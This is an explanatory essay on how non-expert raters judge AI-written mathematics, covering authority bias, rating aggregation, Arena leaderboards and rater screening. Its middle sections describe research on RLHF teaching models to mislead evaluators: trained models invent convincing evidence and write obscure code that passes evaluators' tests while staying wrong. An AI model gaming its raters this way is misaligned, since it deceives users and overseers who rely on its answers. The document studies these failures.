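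One argument, from a talk by Timothy Gowers, gave informal reasons to believe that the decimal expansion of π contains a million sevens in a row, which nobody has proved. Participants who knew that Gowers was the author found it 8 percentage points more persuasive on average. Another argument used a picture to support a theorem about fixed points. Naming its author, the mathematician J. E. Littlewood, raised the researchers' ratings by 17 points but did not raise the students'. Many students commented that a picture is not a proof, which suggests that the name didn't sway them because they had already made up their minds.

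The third argument was a proof by induction from an undergraduate textbook. Participants found it about 80% persuasive on average, and naming the textbook made no significant difference. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos wondered whether the proof was too simple or the textbook not authoritative enough, so they ran a second experiment in which 71 American mathematicians rated a harder proof by George Pólya. His name made no difference either. In a third experiment, they told 214 mathematicians to base their ratings only on the information in the argument, but the names of Gowers and Littlewood still raised the ratings.

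Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that an argument's source affects readers' judgments only when reading the argument leaves them uncertain. If they are right, non-expert raters should be especially open to this influence, because they will be unsure about proofs that an expert could judge with confidence. The researchers did not test this, but they predict that a source's reputation could also affect ratings of formal proofs if the proofs were very difficult or the readers were short of time.

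Relying on a source in this way is often sensible. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that some mathematicians sometimes become highly confident of a result on someone else's authority, and sometimes remain less than fully convinced by a proof they have read. One participant in the authority experiments reasoned that a reputable mathematician would mention any contrary evidence he knew of. This assumes that the author knows the subject well enough to have come across a counterexample and is honest enough to report it, and a chatbot's polished answer is not evidence of either.

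Automation bias is the same kind of trust, placed in a machine. Hosking and colleagues cite work by Robinette and colleagues (2016) on emergency evacuations, which found that people strongly trusted robots even when they had evidence against doing so. Similar trust may have affected the newcomers to statistics who deferred to Li and colleagues' chatbot. But most studies of chatbot answers cannot separate trust in the machine from the effects of fluent writing, because participants believe that every answer came from a chatbot. Dahlkemper and colleagues, for example, labelled all their physics answers as ChatGPT's, including the one they had written themselves. A study using Inglis and Mejia-Ramos's design would separate the two by showing raters the same wrong proof, attributed at random to a language model, a student or a mathematician.

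A model's record on similar problems is a better reason to trust it than the fact that it is a machine. If a model solves 95% of the problems in some class, a user who accepts its answers will be right 95% of the time. But this reasoning is circular for a rater evaluating the model. A rater who accepts every answer because the model is usually right also accepts every wrong answer, and those ratings then improve the model's reputation further.

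### How training on approval can select for persuasive errors

In RLHF, surface cues that mislead raters can become more common, because the ratings help determine how the model writes later answers. For example, if people approve more wrong answers when those answers sound confident, the reward model can learn to score confident-sounding answers higher, and training will then make the model sound confident more often.

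A hypothetical model solves 50 of 100 problems. Raters approve 90% of its correct answers, 30% of its wrong answers when these are plainly written, and 70% when they are polished. With plain writing, the raters approve 45 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, 60 in total. If training teaches the model only to polish its wrong answers, the raters approve 35 of them instead of 15. Total approvals rise to 80, although the model still solves only 50 problems, and the raters' accuracy falls from 80% to 60%.

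Training on human ratings pushes a model toward convincing writing most strongly on problems it cannot solve. Finding the right answer is a good way to earn approval when the model can do so, but on harder problems, more convincing writing may be the only way to score better. This requires no intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scored well. Developers who read a few outputs themselves could also miss this, because the same writing may persuade them.

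Hosking and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence that training on human feedback may make models sound more assertive. Crowdworkers' ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose outputs received similar quality ratings. But the models differed in many other ways, so a proper test needs to compare the same model before and after training.

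### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran that comparison on two tasks. In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

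The researchers first trained two small models, Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming, to imitate existing solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on preference votes from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site.

There were not enough human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so Wen and colleagues built a substitute. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly relied on simple tests, writing an average of 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever a program passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between different evaluators. The correlation between the verdicts and actual correctness was only 0.49.

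The evaluators had relevant skills. For reading, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. For programming, they hired 10 university students experienced in Python. They screened a larger group for each task and dropped reading evaluators who agreed blindly with the model and programming evaluators who cheated or were careless. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

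The evaluators had 3 minutes to judge each reading answer and 10 minutes to judge each program. The reading evaluators could look at the passage, but it would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The programming evaluators could run the code on their own tests. All evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as acceptance.

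| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | f, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The researchers calculated f only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, to make the comparison fair.

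The other two columns suggest where the extra approval came from. Accepting another wrong output raises both the approval rate and the evaluators' error rate, while accepting another correct output raises approval but lowers the error rate. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4. If the share of correct programs had stayed constant, practically all the extra approval would have gone to wrong programs. In the first reading case, errors rose by much more than approval, which suggests that evaluators also accepted fewer of the correct answers than before.

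Training the model also changed how confident evaluators were in their verdicts. Evaluators judging reading-comprehension answers more often said they were 100% sure that a wrong answer was right, while those judging programs mostly moved to 75%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the programming evaluators knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. These percentages are not true probabilities, because the payments discouraged evaluators from choosing 50%.

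Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible or lazy evaluators do not explain the results. Evaluators on the reading task used the full three minutes both before and after training. Those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them.

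### What made the errors persuasive

In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions were more convincing after training. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily. After training, it more often defended the same answer throughout.

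Training also made the programs more persuasive. They became less readable, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on their own tests. The trained model's wrong programs often passed those tests. One evaluator was completely sure that a program was correct after it passed all four of the evaluator's tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The trained model also made fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

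A wrong answer can gain approval if its argument is so fluent that a rater skips checking it, or so obscure that only crude checks are possible, such as trying a few small numbers. Someone who tests the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime will get the primes 43, 47 and 53 for n = 1, 2 and 3. The claim first fails at n = 40, where the value is 1,681, or 41 × 41. Training for legibility, which aims to make a model's reasoning easier to check, is a response to the problem of obscure arguments.

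In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness. Correctness improved, and f rose far less than under the imperfect rewards. This is good evidence that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

The programming reward used only the two easiest tests, which arguably made the increase in f almost inevitable. That increase may therefore be weak evidence about RLHF with real human ratings. This concern applies less to the reading task, where both reward models came from human judgements and f rose by even more.

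### How far the results apply to mathematics

Wen and colleagues did not test mathematics, and their models were small and far weaker than current ones, which solve many more problems but may also make subtler mistakes. They also did not compare evaluators of different ability, so their results do not show that people who could not do the task themselves were easier to mislead. Time limits often kept skilled evaluators from completing a proper check, which probably put them in a position similar to a non-expert rater's. Unlimited time could have allowed them to finish the check, but it might not help a rater who does not know the necessary mathematics.

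How convincing wrong mathematics looks also depends on how developers train their models. When a program rewards a mathematical model for matching a stored final answer, raters' preferences do not affect the reward. This training resembles Wen and colleagues' control experiment, in which the reading model's explanations remained unconvincing because only its choice of answer counted. Rewarding final answers does not make the reasoning correct either, as the flawed solutions in Wang and colleagues' data illustrate.

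A proof has no final answer for a program to match. Unless developers can translate it into a formal language and check it there, they have to rely on the judgement of people or other models. The risk of rewarding persuasive errors is therefore greatest for proofs, which non-expert raters find hardest to check.

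## What happens when many non-expert ratings are combined

Researchers, developers and comparison sites usually combine hundreds or thousands of ratings so that random mistakes largely cancel out. But if raters are more likely to miss one model's mistakes than another's, collecting more ratings will not correct the bias and will make the wrong result look more certain.

### Two models in the wrong order

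In an invented example, model A answers 70% of a set of problems correctly and model B answers 60%. Non-expert raters accept 90% of the correct answers from either model, so the true acceptance rate, t, is 0.9 for both. They accept 30% of A's wrong answers, which are plainly written, and 80% of B's, which are more polished, so the false acceptance rate, f, is 0.3 for A and 0.8 for B.

With p again standing for the share of answers that are correct, the share that raters accept is

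score = p × t + (1 − p) × f.

This is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72 for A and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86 for B. B leads by 14 percentage points although it solves fewer problems. Both scores are too high, A's by 2 points and B's by 26.

The difference between the two values of f causes the reversal. If raters accepted 80% of both models' wrong answers, A would score 87% and B 86%. The order would be correct, but most of the gap between the models would disappear. Even poor raters can rank models correctly if they are equally poor at judging each one and t is higher than f.

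If A's f is 0.3, B overtakes A once B's f exceeds 0.45. A 15-point difference is plausible, since Wen and colleagues found that training on an imperfect reward raised f by 18 to 24 points.

### Majority voting

A common remedy is to have three people rate each answer and accept the majority verdict. If each rater independently accepts an answer with probability q, at least two of the three accept it with probability 3q² − 2q³. This raises t from 0.9 to 0.972. It lowers A's f from 0.3 to 0.216, but raises B's from 0.8 to 0.896, so the gap between the scores widens. Still larger panels widen it further:

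| Raters per answer | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 74.5% | 94.2% |
| 11 | 72.3% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 70.0% | 100.0% |

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority can be trusted. Suppose that voters answer a yes-or-no question, that each is more likely to be right than wrong, and that their errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is instead more likely to be wrong, the majority's chance of being right approaches zero.

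Raters of B's wrong answers are in the second situation, because each has only a 20% chance of rejecting such an answer. Condorcet's condition has to hold for wrong answers separately, which requires an f below 0.5. The raters' 62% accuracy across all of B's answers is therefore not enough to satisfy it.

Even when f is low, adding raters may not help if they make the same errors. The table assumes that each rater has a 30% chance of accepting any wrong answer from A, independently of the other raters. Suppose instead that 30% of A's wrong answers contain a mistake that nobody notices, and that everyone catches the mistakes in the rest. Each rater's f is still 0.3, but a majority vote now accepts 30% of the wrong answers, however many raters there are.

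Raters' mistakes probably fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared. Some shared errors are likely because raters see the same text and many of them respond to the same surface cues. If different raters' verdicts on wrong answers have a correlation of 0.2, averaging 100 verdicts per answer reduces noise only about as much as averaging five independent ones, and adding more raters hardly helps.

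A stricter rule accepts an answer only if every rater accepts it. This lowers f, but it also lowers t. In the example, if the raters' errors are independent, A regains the lead only with 12 raters per answer, and a panel of that size rejects 72% of correct answers.

### Correcting a score for rater error

If t and f are known, rearranging the formula for the score gives the share of correct answers:

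p = (score − f) / (t − f).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With each model's own f, it recovers the truth:

- A: (0.72 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.42 / 0.6 = 70%
- B: (0.86 − 0.8) / (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.1 = 60%

Measuring f once, on a mixed batch of wrong answers, and using it for every model can make the comparison between models less accurate. If the measured value were 0.5, the formula would give 0.22 / 0.4 = 55% for A and 0.36 / 0.4 = 90% for B, widening B's false lead from 14 points to 35.

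Measuring f separately for each model avoids this error, but the estimate can still be very imprecise. Dividing by t − f magnifies any error in the inputs, and for B that difference is only 0.1. If the researchers measured B's f as 0.76 instead of 0.80, the formula would give 71%, and if they measured it as 0.84, it would give 33%. The same errors in A's f would change its estimate only to 72% or 68%.

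Measuring f takes expert labels. To estimate B's share of correct answers with a standard error of 5 points, experts would have to identify about 1,000 wrong answers for the raters to judge. Without any raters, the experts could get the same precision by labelling about 100 randomly chosen answers from B. The correction is therefore most useful when raters can already tell correct answers from wrong ones fairly well.

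### Estimating rater error without reference labels

In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate each rater's error rates from the ratings alone. They applied it to doctors' assessments of patients whose true condition was unknown. For verdicts on mathematics, the method works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the probability that each answer is correct, such as the share of raters who accepted it.
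2. Treating those probabilities as if they were true, estimate p for the whole batch, and t and f for each rater.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each answer is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 gives more weight to better raters. The odds that an answer is correct start at p / (1 − p). Each rater who accepted the answer multiplies the odds by their own t / f, and each rater who rejected it multiplies the odds by their own (1 − t) / (1 − f).

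For example, suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being correct before anyone rates it. A careful rater, who accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, rejects it. Two lenient raters, who each accept 90% of correct answers and 80% of incorrect ones, accept it. The odds that the answer is correct are then 1 × (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.9 / 0.8)² = 0.14, or a probability of about 12%. A majority vote would have accepted the answer.

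The method can identify good raters because accurate raters tend to agree with one another more often than raters who make random errors. It needs at least three raters who have judged some of the same answers, and a reason to think that raters are better than chance, because swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" throughout would fit the data equally well. The standard version gives each rater a single f for all answers, so in the example it should be run separately for A and B.

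The weak point of combining ratings is the assumption that raters judge independently. Among correct answers, and separately among wrong ones, one rater's verdict should not help predict another's, but it does when raters tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose five people rate 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, 10 have obvious mistakes and 30 have a subtle mistake. Four raters catch the obvious mistakes but miss every subtle one, so they all accept the same 90 answers. The fifth makes no errors and accepts only the 60 correct answers.

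| | Truth | Dawid–Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 60% | 90% |
| Four raters who miss subtle mistakes | t = 100%, f = 75% | t = 100%, f = 0% |
| Rater who makes no errors | t = 100%, f = 0% | t = 67%, f = 0% |

Under this method, the 90 answers that most people accepted count as correct, so the only perfect rater appears to reject a third of the correct answers. These estimates reproduce the pattern of verdicts exactly, so a statistician with only the ratings would find no sign of the error.

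### Agreement on grade-school mathematics

Many projects report inter-rater agreement as evidence of quality. In the example, two independent raters would agree on 75% of A's answers and 76% of B's, although their verdicts are right 84% of the time for A and only 62% for B. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would show the difference, at 0.37 for A and 0.02 for B, but only because the raters' errors are independent. Kappa is 1 for the four raters who missed the same subtle mistakes.

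Agreement can also vary widely between similar tasks. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked screened annotators to check a language model's solutions to grade-school word problems. The annotators saw a reference solution and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one.

| Task | Solutions | Agreement | Kappa |
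|---|---|---|---|
| Find the first wrong step | Training set, including wrong final answers | 92% | 0.915 |
| Decide whether the whole solution is correct | Evaluation set, correct final answers only | 87% | 0.34 |

The agreement percentages are close, but the kappas differ widely. Two people picking at random from several steps will seldom choose the same one, so chance accounts for almost none of the 92% agreement. In the evaluation set, annotators accepted most solutions, and the figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement.

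The solutions also differed. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong final answer often has a clear-cut mistake, while a mistake in a solution with the right answer can be more subtle. But not all such mistakes are subtle. In one of their examples, a boat takes in two litres of water for every ten feet it travels. The model divides 2 by 10 and writes that the boat takes in 0.2 litres "for every 10 feet", when it takes in that amount every foot. Its working then gives a total of 1.6 litres, but it records the correct final answer, 16.

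Sometimes the annotator was wrong. The researchers print five solutions that annotators had marked as flawed despite a correct final answer, and say they would have accepted one of them, in which the annotator had objected to a blank line.

Disagreements like these make the published error rates depend heavily on how one combines the verdicts. For one model, the share of solutions with flawed reasoning was 7.9% if both annotators had to object and 31.7% if one objection was enough. For the model with the lowest average rate, 3.4%, the corresponding figures were 0% and 6.8%, so the two annotators never rejected the same solution. The first model has the higher rate under either rule, but the ratings are too noisy to rank several others with averages between 3.4% and 4.4%.

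### From preference votes to a ranking

To turn preference votes into a ranking, comparison sites commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength, s. The probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)).

A computer finds the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. All models share one scale, so two models can be ranked even if voters never compared them directly, as long as a chain of other comparisons connects them. Sites usually report strengths on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. On this scale, a model with a lead of D points wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of votes.

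Voters can also choose between the answers of models A and B. If the models' successes are unrelated, only A is right on 28% of problems (0.7 × 0.4), and only B is right on 18% (0.3 × 0.6). On the remaining 54%, both are right or both are wrong. A voter who can check the answers picks the correct one when only one is correct, and otherwise chooses at random, so A gets 28% + 27% = 55% of this voter's votes. Suppose voters who cannot check like B's polish and choose A only 35% of the time.

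| Share of voters who can check | Votes for A | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | +35 |
| 75% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 45% | −35 |
| 25% | 40% | −70 |
| 0% | 35% | −108 |

A leads only if more than three quarters of voters can check the answers. The threshold is this high because polish helps B more than checking helps A. More votes would not correct the result. If half the voters could check, 10,000 votes would give B a lead of about 35 points with a margin of error of 7, so the false result would look well established.

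### Comparing the crowd with experts

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) is the best-known site of this kind. Visitors vote on answers from two models before learning which models wrote them, and they can also choose "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, tested the quality of the votes on a random sample of comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models. Berkeley graduate students, acting as experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

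The experts agreed with the crowd 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They attribute the gap between the crowd and the experts mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles, which raises the agreement expected by chance and makes these percentages less reassuring. The last column below shows chance agreement estimated from the published win rates, ignoring ties.

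| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Who is compared | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 76% |

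By this rough calculation, knowing a crowd vote adds fairly little to knowing that GPT-4 Turbo usually wins. The second pair of experts did not do much better, which suggests that many prompts had no clearly superior answer.

The crowd still ranked the models in the same order as the experts, but it understated the stronger model's lead. It gave GPT-4 Turbo 81% of wins against Llama, while the experts gave it 87% and 89%. An error of this size doesn't change the ranking when one model is far ahead, but it could when two models are close.

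Chiang and colleagues do not report agreement on mathematical questions separately. Their experts were also generalists, and some prompts may have been outside their fields. Each battle normally gets one vote, from the person who asked the question, so the site cannot calculate inter-rater agreement or apply the Dawid–Skene method without collecting more votes on the same battles.

### Mathematics and expert prompts on Arena

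Arena added a Mathematical leaderboard and an Expert leaderboard in November 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The Expert leaderboard uses only 5.5% of prompts, which Arena selects for their specificity and the depth of reasoning they require.

The choice of prompts can change the ranking. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compares two models from late 2025:

| Model | General score | Expert score |
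|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, Opus would win about 49% of votes on general prompts and 65% on expert ones. Arena attributes the sharper separation to experts' higher standards. Those standards may contribute, but the prompts also differed, and Opus may be better at hard questions. To separate the two explanations, experts and ordinary visitors would have to vote on the same pairs of answers.

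Arena identifies experts by their prompts and does not test whether they can judge the answers. A specialized question suggests that a specialist wrote it, but people often ask questions because they do not know the answer, and a visitor can paste in an olympiad problem without being able to solve it. The Expert leaderboard probably has a higher share of voters who can check the answers than the general leaderboard does, but nobody has published an estimate of that share for mathematics.

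Arena also corrects for some biases statistically, by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. Arena found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. It added a term for each effect. In simplified form, the difference in strength becomes

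s_A − s_B + b × x,

where x indicates whether A has the advantage, for example by being on the left, and b is the size of the effect, which the computer estimates from the votes. "Style control" applies the same idea to the way answers are written, such as their length and formatting.

A correction term works well for position, because an answer's being on the left has nothing to do with its quality. Style is harder to separate from quality, since one proof may be longer because it covers a case the other omits. A term can correct for false steps that raters miss only if someone has recorded which answers contain them.

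In July 2026, Arena launched an optional ranking that combines votes with checks of factual claims, and gives the checks a default weight of 25%. Arena had by then labelled more than 2 million claims from real conversations. Its *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a claim as factual if credible sources on the internet show it to be true. The checks should therefore catch a misquoted theorem more easily than an invalid step in a new proof, which no website is likely to discuss.

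### Criticism of the public rankings

Much of the criticism of Arena concerns how companies use it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers who had submitted their own model objected that a few companies could test several variants in private. They also complained that the site sampled their model less often than proprietary ones, in a passage the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog.

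Private testing inflates scores even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten identical variants, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 Elo points. The best of the ten will score about 15 points too high on average. If the variants differ in style, the company may also choose the one voters find most appealing rather than the most accurate one.

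In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for votes. Mark Zuckerberg, in an interview excerpt that Willison (2025) reproduces, said it was "relatively easy" to tune a version that "could be way at the top". The version Meta released to the public had no such tuning and ranked lower. This shows that a developer can raise a model's rank by optimising for voters' preferences, though it does not prove that the tuned version was less accurate.

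Arena replied that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Willison reports that the site published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the public version and changed its policies. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of a model that it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. It also removes voters whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. That filter should catch people who vote at random, but not those who consistently choose the more polished answer, if most other voters do the same.

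These changes make the rankings fairer to the competing companies, but they have less bearing on whether voters notice mathematical errors. The site's growth to over 82 million votes, by Arena's count, also does little to help voters notice them.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that voters became more likely over time to rate both answers as bad, another problem that affects verdicts on single answers more than preferences. They studied about 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The rise also appeared when they followed individual voters over time. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

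Chen and colleagues think voters' standards rose as they got used to better models. If raters of mathematics become stricter in the same way, both t and f will fall over time, and a correction based on last year's values will be wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring the drift by having people judge some unchanged models in every period. In their data, this reduced the average monthly trend from 1.40 points to 0.19.

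Their finding favours preference votes for comparisons over time, but stable results can still be inaccurate. If half the voters in the example could check the mathematics, B would lead by 35 points every month.

### What a reward model learns from biased votes

Developers also commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula to train reward models on preference votes, giving each answer a score instead of giving each model a strength. Random errors in the votes do limited damage. If 90% of careful voters prefer the correct answer, and a random 20% of all votes are then reversed, the correct answer still gets 74% of the votes. The reward model can still learn the right preference, but it will need more data.

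A bias shared by many raters can make the majority prefer an incorrect proof. Suppose raters compare a correct but plain proof with a wrong but polished one. Those who can check the proofs choose the correct one 95% of the time, and the others choose it 30% of the time. The correct proof then wins a majority only if at least 31% of raters can check the proofs.

The share of voters who can check an answer depends on the problem. If 80% can check a school algebra problem, the correct answer wins 82% of the votes. If 10% can check a research-level proof, the correct one wins about 37%. A reward model that fits both sets of votes will score correct answers higher in algebra and polished ones higher in research mathematics. Developers who test it on problems with known answers, which tend to be easier, could conclude that it works well.

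Optimising against the reward model then makes the problem worse. Suppose a language model writes a polished but wrong proof in 10% of its attempts, and the reward model scores such proofs above all others. If the system makes ten attempts and returns the highest-scoring one, the user gets a polished wrong proof 65% of the time. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, training against a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes likewise made wrong answers more convincing.

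However, a reward model does not always reproduce the errors in its labels. Uesato and colleagues trained one to predict only whether a solution would reach the right final answer. Its predictions matched human judgements of individual steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the final answer. When they used this reward model to train a language model, 5.5% of the solutions with correct final answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 12.4% after training on final answers directly.

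This worked because wrong steps in these problems usually lead to wrong answers, so checking the steps was a good way to predict the label. Training a reward model on votes that favour polish lacks this advantage, because polish is easy to recognise and predicts the votes well. Finding a subtle error is difficult and hardly improves the prediction if few voters notice it.

A public ranking may not reveal the damage if its votes have the same bias. Arena (2026) reports that training on 5 million of its own votes, combined with rewards based on explicit criteria, lifted an image model to second place on its live image ranking. For images, appealing to voters is a large part of the goal, but a mathematical model trained the same way could climb a ranking by becoming either more accurate or more persuasive, and the votes alone would not show which.

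## Ways to get reliable judgements from raters with limited expertise

Extra votes do not remove a bias that raters share, so making ratings more reliable requires choosing raters differently, changing what they read, or deciding part of the verdict without them. Each of these can lower f, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, but several also lower t, the share of correct answers they accept.

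### Screening raters by test

Uesato and colleagues, who studied grade-school word problems, screened annotators with solutions whose first mistake was already known. Candidates had to find that mistake in at least three of four solutions. The researchers later removed raters whose labels matched other people's less than 75% of the time. They also dropped some ambiguous problems, and the two steps together removed about 20% of their data.

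A four-item test is enough to exclude people who are guessing, but it lets through many mediocre raters. If the pass mark is three, someone who finds each mistake with probability q passes with probability 4q³(1 − q) + q⁴. This is 95% for a strong candidate with q = 0.9 and 31% for a weak one with q = 0.5. If half the candidates are strong and half are weak, about a quarter of those who pass are weak. With 20 items and a pass mark of 15, 99% of the strong candidates would pass but only 2% of the weak ones.

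A test of only wrong solutions also gives no information about t, because it doesn't measure how often a candidate objects to a correct step. Removing raters who disagree with their colleagues filters out careless ones, but it can also remove the only person who notices a mistake.

### Solving the problem before judging the answer

In *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) had annotators solve each question before deciding whether it was sound. The collection had 4,000 questions and 2,000 answers based on school and competition problems, many of them with known errors. The 30 annotators were graduate students in science and engineering who had passed a screening on their English, entrance-examination marks and undergraduate mathematics. Two people labelled each item independently, and experts settled disagreements. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who was less than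 90% accurate against the agreed labels.

Agreement on whether an answer was correct, measured by a version of kappa, was 0.87 for the easier answers and 0.76 for the harder ones. The project took two months and cost about $50,000, roughly $8 per item. Every annotator followed the same protocol, so the results cannot show how much of the agreement came from solving the problem first and how much from the screening, the double labelling or the expert review.

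Having raters solve the problem first probably lowers f. A rater who has their own answer will notice when the model's is different, and then has to find out which one is wrong. A rater who gets stuck learns that they may not be able to judge the problem, and getting stuck is better evidence of this than a guess made after reading the question.

In a hypothetical comparison of this with filtering on self-rated confidence, 50 of 100 raters can solve a problem and accept 10% of wrong answers to it, while the other 50 cannot solve it and accept 60%.

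| Who may rate | Able raters kept | Unable raters kept | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 | 50 | 35% |
| Those who feel confident | 40 | 25 | 29% |
| Those who solve it correctly | 45 | 5 | 15% |

The confidence filter helps a little and takes almost no extra work. How much it helps depends on how many unable raters feel confident. The solving filter is much better in this example, but it only works when someone knows the right answer. When nobody does, raters can still solve the problem first, but this only gives them an answer to compare with the model's.

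Raters who solve a problem before judging it can also miss a fault in information that the solution doesn't need. One of the prompts that Liang and colleagues used to generate flawed questions includes an example that asks for the area of a rectangle 10 metres long and 5 metres wide, with a stated perimeter of 50 metres. A solver multiplies 10 by 5 to get 50 square metres and never uses the perimeter, which should be 30 metres. Raters also can't realistically be expected to solve a research problem that took its author months.

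### Letting raters decline

The mathematicians who judged First Proof solutions for *RMA* could call a solution inconclusive and could decline a problem outside their field. They were instructed to report uncertainty rather than guess. They were paid for their time regardless of verdict, so they had no financial reason to hide their doubts.

The published verdicts for the first batch cover 56 solutions by six systems: 16 correct, 33 incorrect and 7 inconclusive. Four of the seven inconclusive solutions came from a single system based on GPT-5.2, which also had three solutions judged correct and three judged incorrect. Its success rate is therefore 30% if none of the inconclusive solutions is correct and 70% if they all are. Forcing a choice between correct and incorrect would have produced a single rate that hid this uncertainty.

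However, "inconclusive" has several meanings in this study. An expert could choose it because the proof had a gap that looked repairable, or because a specialised claim was hard to verify. The researchers also recorded it whenever the experts disagreed. They did not ask a second group to judge the same solutions without the "inconclusive" option, so the study does not measure how much the option reduced false acceptance.

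Letting raters abstain lowers f (the share of wrong answers they accept) only to the extent that they feel unsure about those answers. A rater who is certain that a persuasive wrong answer is correct will not abstain. Suppose a rater who must judge every answer accepts 40 of 100 wrong answers and 80 of 100 correct ones. When allowed to abstain, the rater does so on 50 of the wrong answers, including 30 of those 40, and on 30 of the correct ones, including 25 of those 80. Then f falls from 40% to 10%, t (the share of correct answers accepted) falls from 80% to 55%, and 80 of the 200 answers go to someone better qualified.

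If raters can abstain, they can base that decision on the answer itself, which a filter on self-rated confidence does not allow. For example, a rater can abstain when a proof uses a theorem they do not know.

### Reference solutions, extra time and seeded errors

A reference solution gives raters some of the knowledge they lack, and it is most useful for catching a missing case or a wrong final answer. It can also mislead them into rejecting a correct proof that takes a different route. The AI judge made this mistake when it marked three proofs wrong for omitting a case that the problem had not asked for. This method can't be used for open problems, which have no reference solution.

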